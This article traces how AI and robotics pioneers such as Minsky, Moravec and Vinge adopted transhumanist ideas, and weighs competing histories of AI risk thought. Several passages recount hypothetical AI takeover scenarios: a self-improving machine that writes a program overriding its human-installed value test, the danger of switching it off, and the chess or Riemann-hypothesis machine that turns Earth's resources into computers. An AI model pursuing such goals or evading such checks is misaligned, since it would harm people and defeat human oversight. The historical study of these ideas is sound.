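# AI and robotics pioneers who embraced transhumanist visions

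## The people, the terms and the dispute over origins

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. In the second half of the twentieth century, several leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics adopted this view or one close to it. Some thought people would one day move their minds into computers, and some thought intelligent machines would replace humanity as the leading form of life on Earth. They published these ideas under their own names, while holding senior posts and after winning major prizes.

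These pioneers' careers bear on a dispute about the origins of AI risk thought, meaning the arguments that advanced AI could escape human control or destroy humanity, and the proposals to prevent this. One account traces it to scientists, and another to enthusiasts who met through magazines, conferences and email lists. Anyone who believes the two histories were separate has to account for the people who were both eminent scientists and transhumanists.

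### Five careers

Marvin Minsky joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958 and co-founded its AI Laboratory a year later. In 1969 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science (MIT News, *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88*). Hans Moravec was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. Ray Kurzweil invented a reading machine for blind people and holds the US National Medal of Technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of long-range predictions about technology, gives his title at Google as "AI Visionary". Ben Goertzel, who has a doctorate in mathematics, helped start the academic conferences on artificial general intelligence in 2008.

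Minsky won his prize for AI research and Kurzweil won his for inventions, so neither prize was an endorsement of a forecast about humanity's future.

### The terms

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a magazine essay on the beliefs of Silicon Valley, Brennan lists indefinitely long lives and new senses such as echolocation among the enhancements that transhumanists want. Spectacles bring poor sight back to the human norm, but an implant that let its owner navigate in the dark by echo, as bats do, would go beyond that norm, and transhumanists favour building it.

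Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Moravec called it transmigration. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an essay for *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) explained why he thought a working copy of a brain was possible. Living systems generally tolerate variation in the smaller systems within them, so a copyist would not need every minute detail, and it should be enough to reproduce each part's important effects on the other parts. For example, an artificial part could replace a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, if it passed on the same signals under the same conditions. On this view, a brain rebuilt entirely from such parts would go on thinking as before. This leaves open whether the result would be the same person or only a very good copy, a question that is especially pressing if the original brain survives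 the procedure.

Machine successors are intelligent machines that take over from humans as the leading form of life. According to a 1995 *Wired* headline in Elon University's collection of old predictions, Moravec expected robots to be as smart as people by 2040 and then to displace them. Unlike an upload, which begins as a person's mind, a successor need never have been human. Minsky gave this difference little weight. He wrote that people who replaced every part of the body and brain would be turning themselves into machines, and he saw little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them".

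An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design better machines. In a simple case, a program would write an improved version of itself, which would write a further improvement, and so on without human help.

The word singularity has had several meanings. The physicist and mathematician John von Neumann used it in conversation in the 1950s for a point in accelerating technical progress beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, tied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In his account, old models of the world stop working at that point, and nobody can foresee beforehand what comes after. Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, gave the example of writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real technology. They had once set the unknowable millions of years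 ahead, but were now meeting "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner. Kurzweil uses the word for a merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045. Fisher and Severini cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, but Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found in *Unsocial Intelligence* that researchers' definitions rest on incompatible values and assumptions. A research community around Goertzel also took AGI as its name in the 2000s. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. This wording is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Burden et al. (2023) quote in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

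### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. He sketched it in a 1959 report and set it out more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He then argues in three steps.

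1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. There would then be an explosion of intelligence that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

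Good wrote that the conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition, along with the sentence about survival. He also notes that the condition is odd, because it has people relying on the machine to tell them how to control it.

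The claim about design follows from the definition, but the explosion also requires an assumption about speed. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits inside two years. If the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. Good's passage gives no rate. Vinge expected the intervals to shrink, but he also described how the process might never start. In that scenario, people prove unable to automate hardware design, so hardware performance levels off and no runaway follows.

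Good also considered whether anyone would build the first such machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without claiming to have shown it, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

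Vinge accepted Good's idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he wrote that the resulting machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Predicting, welcoming and fearing

The claim that machines will succeed humanity is a forecast, while gladness or fear about it is a judgement. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the forecast, the gladness and the fear, partly because the same sentence can serve as a promise or a warning.

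Moravec both predicted machine successors and welcomed them. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, under a headline saying that he "isn't worried", he spoke of building "robot children" suited to new conditions. Minsky borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and answered yes to the question in his own title, because the robots "will be our children". Vinge made a forecast at least as bold, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he feared it. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and said that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away than from twenty. Even the kind outcome he could imagine, in which humans became their own successors, unsettled him. Kurzweil is hopeful, but he predicts a merger in which humans become part of whatever comes next, rather than separate machine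 successors.

By 1998, Good still expected ultraintelligent machines, but his hope had turned to fear that no one would control them. That year, when the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave him an award, he supplied a short biography in the third person, which Barrat later obtained from Good's former assistant. In it, Good recalled his opening line about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

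Fear can therefore come from a factual belief or from a value judgment. Good changed his mind about a factual question, whether people would keep control. Moravec and a critic might agree on every fact, including the displacement of humanity, and still disagree about whether it would be a loss. Evidence about how machines behave could settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

Careless sorting can distort the history. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to prevent AI catastrophe, listed Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* among past work on AI safety and rapid AI takeoff. That was reasonable if the list was meant to collect forecasts of machines overtaking people, but a reader who took it for a list of worried authors would wrongly conclude that Moravec was one of them.

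### Two accounts of where AI risk thought came from

The scientific lineage starts with people who built or theorised about the first computers. Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published an article on the moral and technical consequences of automation. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell later credited him with clearly stating the danger of setting loose an optimising process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives. Good's paper followed. In this account, which Burden et al. give at length, later academics made rigorous the worries that scientists had voiced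 from the start.

The subcultural lineage starts much later, with the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in California in 1988 and had its own magazine, conferences and email list. The singularitarians came out of these and similar circles. They think a singularity is likely and try to bring it about or make it go well. In 2000 one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which set out to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It later turned to the dangers of unfriendly AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this account, thinking about AI risk developed within a movement that hoped for immortality and superhuman minds, and universities and companies later adopted it. Some critics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres in the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace the drive to build AGI further back, to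 twentieth-century eugenics.

People care where the worry about AI began because its origin affects how credible it seems, though the origin can't show whether the worry is correct. The worry sounds like a scientific finding if it began with Turing, and like a creed if it began on a mailing list for people who hoped to live forever.

### What a clean split would require

Both accounts could be true if thinking about AI risk had two parallel sources. To count as separate, the two would need to involve different people, appear in different places of publication, and rest on arguments that do not depend on one another.

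The requirement about people is the easiest to check and also the easiest to misuse. Someone belongs to both lines if they did recognised scientific work and also wrote for the subculture, spoke at its meetings or advised its organisations. Holding a transhumanist opinion is weaker evidence. Minsky's wish to live for centuries does not by itself make him an Extropian or a contributor to AI risk thought.

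Some of these works are hard to classify by where they were published. Good's paper came out in *Advances in Computers*, a scholarly series, and the Extropians had their own magazine. Vinge, however, presented his 1993 essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and later published a slightly changed version in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the Californian counterculture. Minsky's essay appeared in *Scientific American*, which is neither a research journal nor a fan magazine.

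Independence of argument matters most, since ideas can travel between people who never meet. The test is whether one line's case would still stand, and whether its members would have arrived at it, without anything the other line wrote. Dates and citations help answer this. Good published his 1965 paper more than twenty years before the Extropians existed, so it could have influenced their movement but not the reverse. Vinge quotes Good's passage and builds on it, and both a sympathetic history and a hostile one recognize this influence. Burden et al., the sympathetic one, say that Vinge draws heavily on Good. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a sharp attack on speculation about AI, describes Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge as extending the ideas of von Neumann and Good into an end-times vision.

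Resemblance alone proves little, because two writers can reach the same idea separately or take it from the same novel. Good himself pointed to that possibility. Just after the passage about docility, he remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously (reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

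## Marvin Minsky at MIT, 1958 to 2016

Minsky had been a leading AI researcher for nearly four decades when he asked in 1994 whether robots would inherit the Earth. In 1951, as a graduate student at Princeton, he and Dean Edmonds built the first artificial neural network in hardware, a machine that learned by adjusting connections loosely modelled on those between nerve cells. In 1956 he helped organise the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. He also invented a type of microscope, proved theorems about very simple machines that can carry out any computation, and wrote *Perceptrons* (1969), a book on the limits of simple neural networks, with his MIT colleague Seymour Papert.

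Minsky's best-known theory bears directly on his transhumanism. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described a mind as a large collection of specialised processes. If he was right, minds have no single essential ingredient, and engineers who understood the processes could put them into a computer.

### Forecasts of the 1960s

In 1961, aged 33, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he went further, saying he was convinced that within a generation few kinds of intellectual work would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes both statements.

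The first forecast is hedged with "may" and allows plenty of time, but Minsky died in 2016 without seeing it come true. The second is unhedged and, if a generation is about thirty years, had failed by the late 1990s. Many of his peers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% expected them to take more than fifty.

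Some listeners resisted Minsky's claims at the time. In a 1961 panel discussion, he said that the IBM 704, a computer from 1954, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. He also bet that the machine would one day read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, called these "nice bets" and asked whether he would live long enough to see the results.

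Minsky's remark about the 704 helps to explain his optimism. He thought that existing machines might already be fast enough but lacked memory and good programs. Anyone who believed this would expect human-level AI fairly soon, because it would not have to wait for decades of hardware progress. According to a figure Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

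### The *Life* article of 1970

In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach's long article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more likely.

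The article also gives a fairly complete argument that people could lose control of such machines. Governments and companies would hand more and more decisions to computers because computers are faster and cheaper. A computer able to write programs would lead to one able to design a better computer, and so on. Darrach quoted Minsky as fearing that "the spiral could get out of control". Programmers might install a test that checked every important decision for its value to people, but an autonomous machine could, without any malice, write another program that overrode the test. Switching the machine off would not be safe either. Minsky compared it to cutting off a country's food supply, and added that the Russians, about three years behind, would then have the Americans at their mercy. Once computers had control, people might never regain it and would live only as long as the machines allowed.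 Minsky supposedly said that, with luck, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets".

According to Darrach, Minsky and Papert believed that researchers had to solve this problem before anyone put computers in charge of essential systems, and Minsky had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research. But when Darrach asked whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm, Minsky smiled and replied, "And why not?"

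The article ends by quoting Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory whose work Minsky had published in a 1968 collection. Quillian hoped that people and the ultimate machines would work together without conflict. If they could not, he said, "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise."

There are good reasons to distrust the quotations. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Minsky vehemently denied the forecast of three to eight years as soon as he saw it in print. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because it was changing computer systems throughout the visit. If so, Darrach invented the opening scene, in which he follows the robot down a corridor and watches it push a ramp into place.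 Muehlhauser, who gathered this testimony, also lists clear errors. Darrach misspelt the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could work on the Moon for months without instructions, although according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor.

In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that the forecast was "made up". By then it had failed, so he had a motive to disown it. His denial in 1970 is better evidence, because the forecast could still have come true. The forecast also fits badly with what he wrote in 1967, when he allowed a generation. In the 1997 interview he recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest endorsement by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981.

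The warnings are harder to judge. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. Without it, nobody can tell whether Minsky objected to the warnings as well as to the date. The line about pets may have started with Ed Fredkin, who was also at MIT. McCorduck (2019) credits him with the idea in *This Could Be Important*, her memoir of the early AI researchers. Minsky may have repeated Fredkin's joke, or Darrach may have misattributed it to Minsky, who was more famous.

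The article is therefore useless as a guide to Minsky's timetable. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* lists Minsky, Turing, Wiener and Good among those who pointed to the risks, and adds that, as far as its authors know, none of them called superintelligence imminent. This is true of Minsky only if he did not make the forecast that *Life* attributed to him. It is debatable in Good's case, because he guessed in 1962 that an explosive development in science would come in 1978.

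The idea that Minsky worried about control has better support, since he wrote in his afterword to Vinge's story *True Names* that one slip in design could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Whoever first said the words quoted in *Life*, the magazine had brought the arguments about self-improvement, the off switch and the arms race to the general public by 1970, eighteen years before the Extropian movement began. Quillian's remark needs the same caution as the other quotations, but if it is authentic, it is a clear early statement that loyalty should go to intelligence rather than to the human species.

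### McCarthy's reply on HAL, 1976

Minsky returned to the subject in a draft paper on the progress of AI, which began with what science fiction writers had imagined. John McCarthy, who had founded the MIT laboratory with Minsky and then started another at Stanford, commented on the draft in September 1976. In his covering letter he complained that Minsky had promised to discuss the problems and promises of AI, and that recounting novelists' opinions was an inadequate way to do so.

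McCarthy's main objection was that stories need a conflict between roughly equal opponents, with important issues at stake and a hero whose efforts decide the outcome, while real trouble with machines need not look like that. He applied this to the "HAL scenario", named after the spaceship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film on which Minsky had been a technical consultant. McCarthy thought it mattered a great deal whether a program gives advice or has operational powers, meaning it can act without a person carrying out its suggestions. In his view, nobody should give operational powers to a program they do not understand well, in an area where its actions could cause a disaster. Even when a program only gives advice, following it trustingly is riskier than using it as a source of ideas.

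McCarthy also thought that it would be difficult and inappropriate to give machines human motives. People seldom have a single goal that governs all the others. Their aims drift from their original causes, change when they are tired, and reflect evolution in conditions unlike those of civilisation. He proposed the simpler approach of having the machine obey its user and fully explain the consequences of every action being considered. He claimed only that the dangers would then differ from those in the novels, not that they would all disappear.

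The proposal would be difficult for both the machine and its user. A program can describe only the consequences it has worked out, and one comparing thousands of plans would produce far more description than anyone could read. Keeping programs in an advisory role also depends on people's restraint. According to the *Life* article, the US Department of Defense might have to surrender military decisions to machines to react quickly enough, and an army in that position would be under pressure to let its advisory programs act on their own.

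### Drexler and nanotechnology

In 1986 Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. Nanotechnology was Drexler's proposal to make materials and machines by placing each atom exactly. He imagined tiny machines called assemblers that could build almost anything this way, including medical robots to clear blocked capillaries. Drexler had not yet earned a doctorate, so the support of Minsky, a Turing Award winner, was valuable to him.

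Minsky later chaired Eric Drexler's doctoral committee. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled that the two discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky told him to write up the ideas, which Drexler was slow to do. Minsky's 1994 essay drew on Drexler's work, using nanotechnology as its construction method and including Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* and Moravec's *Mind Children* in its reading list.

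### The interview of 1993

In May 1993 the science journalist John Horgan spent a day with Minsky at MIT. A former associate had warned him that Minsky liked to say outrageous things, and that he should print only what Minsky said three times. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, revised from a profile in his book *The End of Science*, Horgan (2026) recalls asking Minsky what scientists would do after they had explained the mind. Minsky answered that people might be near their intellectual limits but would soon create machines that surpassed them as scientists. Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science. Minsky called him a racist, apparently in earnest, and added that humans were only "dressed up chimpanzees" and should not remain in "our own present stupid state".

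The accusation, like Quillian's remark, implies that preferring one's own species is a prejudice. But racism wrongs people who have feelings and interests, and Minsky's opponents dispute whether a machine scientist would have any. Minsky told Horgan that consciousness was a "trivial" issue which he had solved, since it was merely a kind of short-term memory for keeping records. He said that by this measure programs in the language LISP, whose steps a user can retrace, were far more conscious than people, a result most readers would take as a reason to doubt the measure.

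Minsky was also enthusiastic about copying minds digitally. With a backup, he could safely try LSD or religious faith, which he regarded as a quick way to destroy a brain. He would have loved to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma felt while playing, but he doubted that he ever could, because he would need all of Ma's memories and would then be Ma instead of himself.

Horgan overstated the point when he read this as an admission that minds are finally unknowable. Minsky doubted that one person could have another's experience, which is no reason to think that a copy of Minsky would fail to think like him. His doubt does count against the hope that people could merge their minds and all survive. In the 1994 essay he imagined a scheme that would review two people's minds and compile a new one from both. By his reasoning about Ma, the result would be a third person.

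### "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?"

The 1994 essay starts with the limits of biology. Average life expectancy had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the longest lives still ended at around 115. Minsky explained this by natural selection, which favours genes that help animals to reproduce early and seldom favours genes that keep them alive once they have raised their young. Cells also make random chemical mistakes, in too many ways for any low-level repair system to correct them all. A computer can keep spare copies of its most important programs and check them regularly, but no animal has a comparable record of which cells belong where. Minsky thought evolution could not produce one, because such thorough correction would stop mutation and leave a species unable to adapt.

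This explains why very long life did not evolve, but biologists might still be able to produce it, as one of Minsky's own examples suggests. The females of one octopus species starve themselves to death after spawning, but they live twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. Minsky also granted that changing a hundred or so genes might give people another century, though it might take changes to many more genes. His preference for machinery over biology therefore rested on a prediction that engineering machines would achieve more than engineering biology.

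He next considered replacing worn-out parts. A heart is only a pump, so an artificial one will do, but a person who received another brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. The brain must therefore be replaced with a copy of itself rather than a transplant. To argue that this could work, Minsky relied on his point that living systems tolerate variation in their smaller parts.

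This is the weakest step in the essay. Tolerance implies that many details of a brain do not matter, but a copyist would still need to know which ones. Minsky wrote that the copyist would need to know how each synapse responds to electric fields, hormones, nutrients and other chemicals nearby, and he gave no method for finding out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had raised the general problem in 1961, in remarks that Muehlhauser reprints. Shannon said that a computer with enough memory can imitate any machine, but only if someone can describe that machine exactly, and that nobody could do so for the brain. Minsky's point about tolerance is a partial answer, since the description could leave out some details, but it would still have to include the ones that matter.

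Minsky's arithmetic for building a brain holds up better. He supposed a brain of a trillion parts and a million machines that each build a thousand parts per second. Together they would build a billion parts per second and finish in about 17 minutes. Later in the essay he puts the number of synapses at around a hundred trillion, which would take 28 hours, still a short time. The machines could multiply by copying themselves. If each machine makes one copy a week, a single machine becomes more than a billion after 30 weeks (2<sup>30</sup> is about 1.07 billion). These sums assume that such machines are possible and have enough energy and raw material. They also leave out the time needed to learn what to build, which is likely to be the slow part.

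To estimate how much a person knows, Minsky used a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. In tests with text, pictures and sounds, nobody learned and later remembered more than about 2 bits per second for long, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Twelve hours of learning a day for 100 years would give:

2 bits × 43,200 seconds × 36,500 days ≈ 3.2 billion bits

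Landauer's estimate of how much a person can remember would fit on a compact disc, and Minsky expected nanotechnology to pack it into something the size of a pea. He therefore thought extra memory would be easy to provide. But the estimate covers only what people can reproduce in a test, and Minsky conceded that there were no well-founded estimates for skills such as painting or skiing. It also doesn't show how much storage a copied brain would need, since a single bit for each of a hundred trillion synapses would take about 30,000 times as much space.

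Minsky then argued that artificial minds could think a million times faster than people, because events in computer chips happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells. To such a mind, half a minute would seem like a year, and an hour like a lifetime. The conversion is correct, since a million half-minutes is about 347 days, but the premise is doubtful because it treats the speed of a component as the speed of the whole. If a chip needed 10,000 steps to reproduce what a synapse does in a single event, a million-fold advantage would shrink to a hundredfold. Shannon had also warned that one machine imitating another generally runs much more slowly. A hundredfold gain could still be enormous. In his 1976 comments, McCarthy said he would accomplish great things if he could multiply his mental efforts by a hundred.

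Minsky had little patience with philosophers who held that machines would always lack some vital ingredient such as consciousness. He thought they assumed what they set out to prove. He replied that a machine with many ways of thinking, able to switch when one failed, would seem conscious to any observer. This reply leaves open whether the machine would actually be conscious.

In the last part of the essay, which concerns values, Minsky described presenting his ideas to several audiences. He was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They expected longer lives to bring boredom and the loss of their friends. His scientist friends, however, said that they could use many centuries. Minsky was worried by the audiences' response and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. He also complained that traditional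 ethics deals almost entirely with individuals and has no answer to questions such as how many mind-children to make and who should decide what they are like.

Much of the argument depends on the closing comparison of robots to children, because parents usually accept that their children will outlive them. Parents accept this partly because their children resemble them and grow up among them. Minsky gave no reason to expect the machines to care about the people who built them, and he offered only a brief warning about the danger of losing control, which was to take care with things that can reproduce themselves.

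### The machine that wanted more computers

Minsky had thought about that danger in more detail. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a proposal for using superintelligent systems safely, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from about 1990 on how goals produce other goals. Minsky observed that an infant might learn language as a step towards getting a drink of water. Similarly, a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers. Chess has so many possible positions that more computing power would always help, and a machine with no other goal would have no reason to leave matter for any other use.

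Minsky's chess player is dangerous even without the human motives that McCarthy had advised against, because it subordinates everything to a single goal. McCarthy had pointed out that people rarely do this. His other recommendation would still help, since a program that only gives advice has no power to seize anything.

A better-known version replaces chess with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that a mathematician working with AI proved in November 2026. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 2003 edition of their AI textbook, credit Minsky with suggesting that a program built to solve it might take over all of Earth's resources to make more powerful supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, traces the idea only "possibly" to him. Drexler recalls hearing the same reasoning from Minsky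 directly, which makes the attribution more credible but does not establish when Minsky first applied it to the Riemann hypothesis.

Singularitarians were using the scenario by 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called it the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, without naming Minsky in that passage, and wrote that people often asked him about failures of this kind. In his version, the machine converts the whole solar system and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky thought this could happen in two ways. First, the machine might want the proof only because a person had asked for it. Destroying that person would then be a blunder, like putting on shoes before socks. He expected a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system to notice the mistake, and expected researchers to see many smaller blunders in the laboratory first. Second, the designers might have made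 the proof the machine's only goal. He thought this would take extraordinary stupidity, because it would leave out everything people take for granted when they ask for a proof, including that they do not want it badly enough to kill six billion people.

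## Hans Moravec and Mind Children, 1976 to 1999

Moravec, from whom Minsky borrowed the phrase "mind-children", developed his ideas about machine successors while trying to get a robot across a room. At Stanford University in the 1970s he worked on the Stanford Cart, a vehicle that carried a television camera and was steered remotely by a large computer. The program compared pictures taken from different positions, used the shift in each object's position to calculate its distance, planned a path around the objects and then turned the wheels. Moravec told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* interview (1995), that in 1979 he finally had a robot that reached its destination three times out of four. It took five hours to travel 90 feet. If it stopped for a picture every two feet, as the Cart did in 1976, that comes to nearly seven minutes per picture.

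In 1980 Moravec received his doctorate and became director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. His new robots were about ten times as fast and as accurate, but several misleading readings in a row could still make one hit a wall. In 1984 he replaced the expensive cameras with $10 ultrasonic range finders and had the program map the space around the robot instead of the objects in it. To his surprise, the robot then found its way reliably and fairly quickly. The laboratory went on to use maps based on probabilities, so that a single bad reading could not determine where the map placed a wall.

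### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year college student, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often they failed completely. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) judged that they performed much worse than a six-month-old baby. He concluded that reasoning is far easier to automate than seeing and moving, although people find reasoning harder. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, Brad Leithauser (1989) gave the example of a robot that learns to play expert chess more easily than it learns to move the pieces.

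Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not well organised for it. People overlook this because everyone can see and walk, while few can play chess well. Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

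This explains well why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but it was a poorer guide to research. Moravec expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics, which would add animal-like abilities to machines a few at a time. He also listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, and researchers trained the most capable ones largely on text and images instead of building them up from robots.

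### Essays from the Stanford doctorate

In May 1976, four years before he finished his doctorate, Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) that AI was making disappointing progress mainly because its computers were about a million times too slow. He compared the problem to flight, which is extremely difficult with a weak engine, whereas "with enough power anything will fly". He accused influential colleagues of snobbery for disdaining engineering and wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics.

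A second essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), followed in July. It predicted that machines would displace humanity and described an operation for moving a mind into a computer. Moravec merged the two essays in *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), revised the second in 1978, and applied the same ideas to the colonisation of space in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978). He wrote all of these while working on the Cart, and he used its slowness as evidence.

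Some of the ideas went back to high school, when Moravec asked a fellow student at what point a person would stop being human if someone replaced their neurons one at a time with artificial parts. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he recalled reading Arthur C. Clarke and A. E. van Vogt from the age of about ten. A giant thinking machine in van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* gave him a lasting interest in building one.

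McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, responded to the first essay within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. Moravec's own figures implied that the laboratory's computer could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if only speed were missing, Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, though slowly.

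Moravec's July essay contains a partial answer, which is that a slow computer also makes the program hard to write. He could often judge a change to the Cart's software only after tens of pictures, which took hours, and many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100. This explains why he had no working program to show, but somebody still had to discover one. McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in processing power.

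### How much computing a brain needs

In one 1976 estimate, Moravec assumed that a brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch 1,000 times a second, and concluded that it was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

For *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in 1988, he started instead from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system, and programmers had written software that did similar work. About ten times a second, the retina reports on features such as edges and movement in a million small patches of the image. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina would take:

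1,000,000 patches × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec then scaled this up to the whole brain. According to *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume. He chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second.

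By Moravec's estimate, matching the human brain would take about a million times the speed of a typical desk computer. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every 20 years since the start of the century. At that rate, a personal computer should match the brain in about 40 years, around 2028. The fastest commercial supercomputer, the Cray 2, was only 10,000 times too slow. Moravec expected supercomputers to close that gap in a little over 20 years, though at the same rate it would take nearly 27.

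He revised the estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The paper appeared in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, while his two books came from university presses.

| | 1988 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 1 billion instructions per second | 1 billion instructions per second |
| Brain relative to retina | 10,000 times, a compromise | 100,000 times, by volume |
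| Whole brain | 10 trillion instructions per second | 100 trillion instructions per second |
| Growth in computing per dollar | 1,000-fold every 20 years | Doubling every year by the late 1990s |
| Personal computer matches brain | Around 2028 | Before 2030 |

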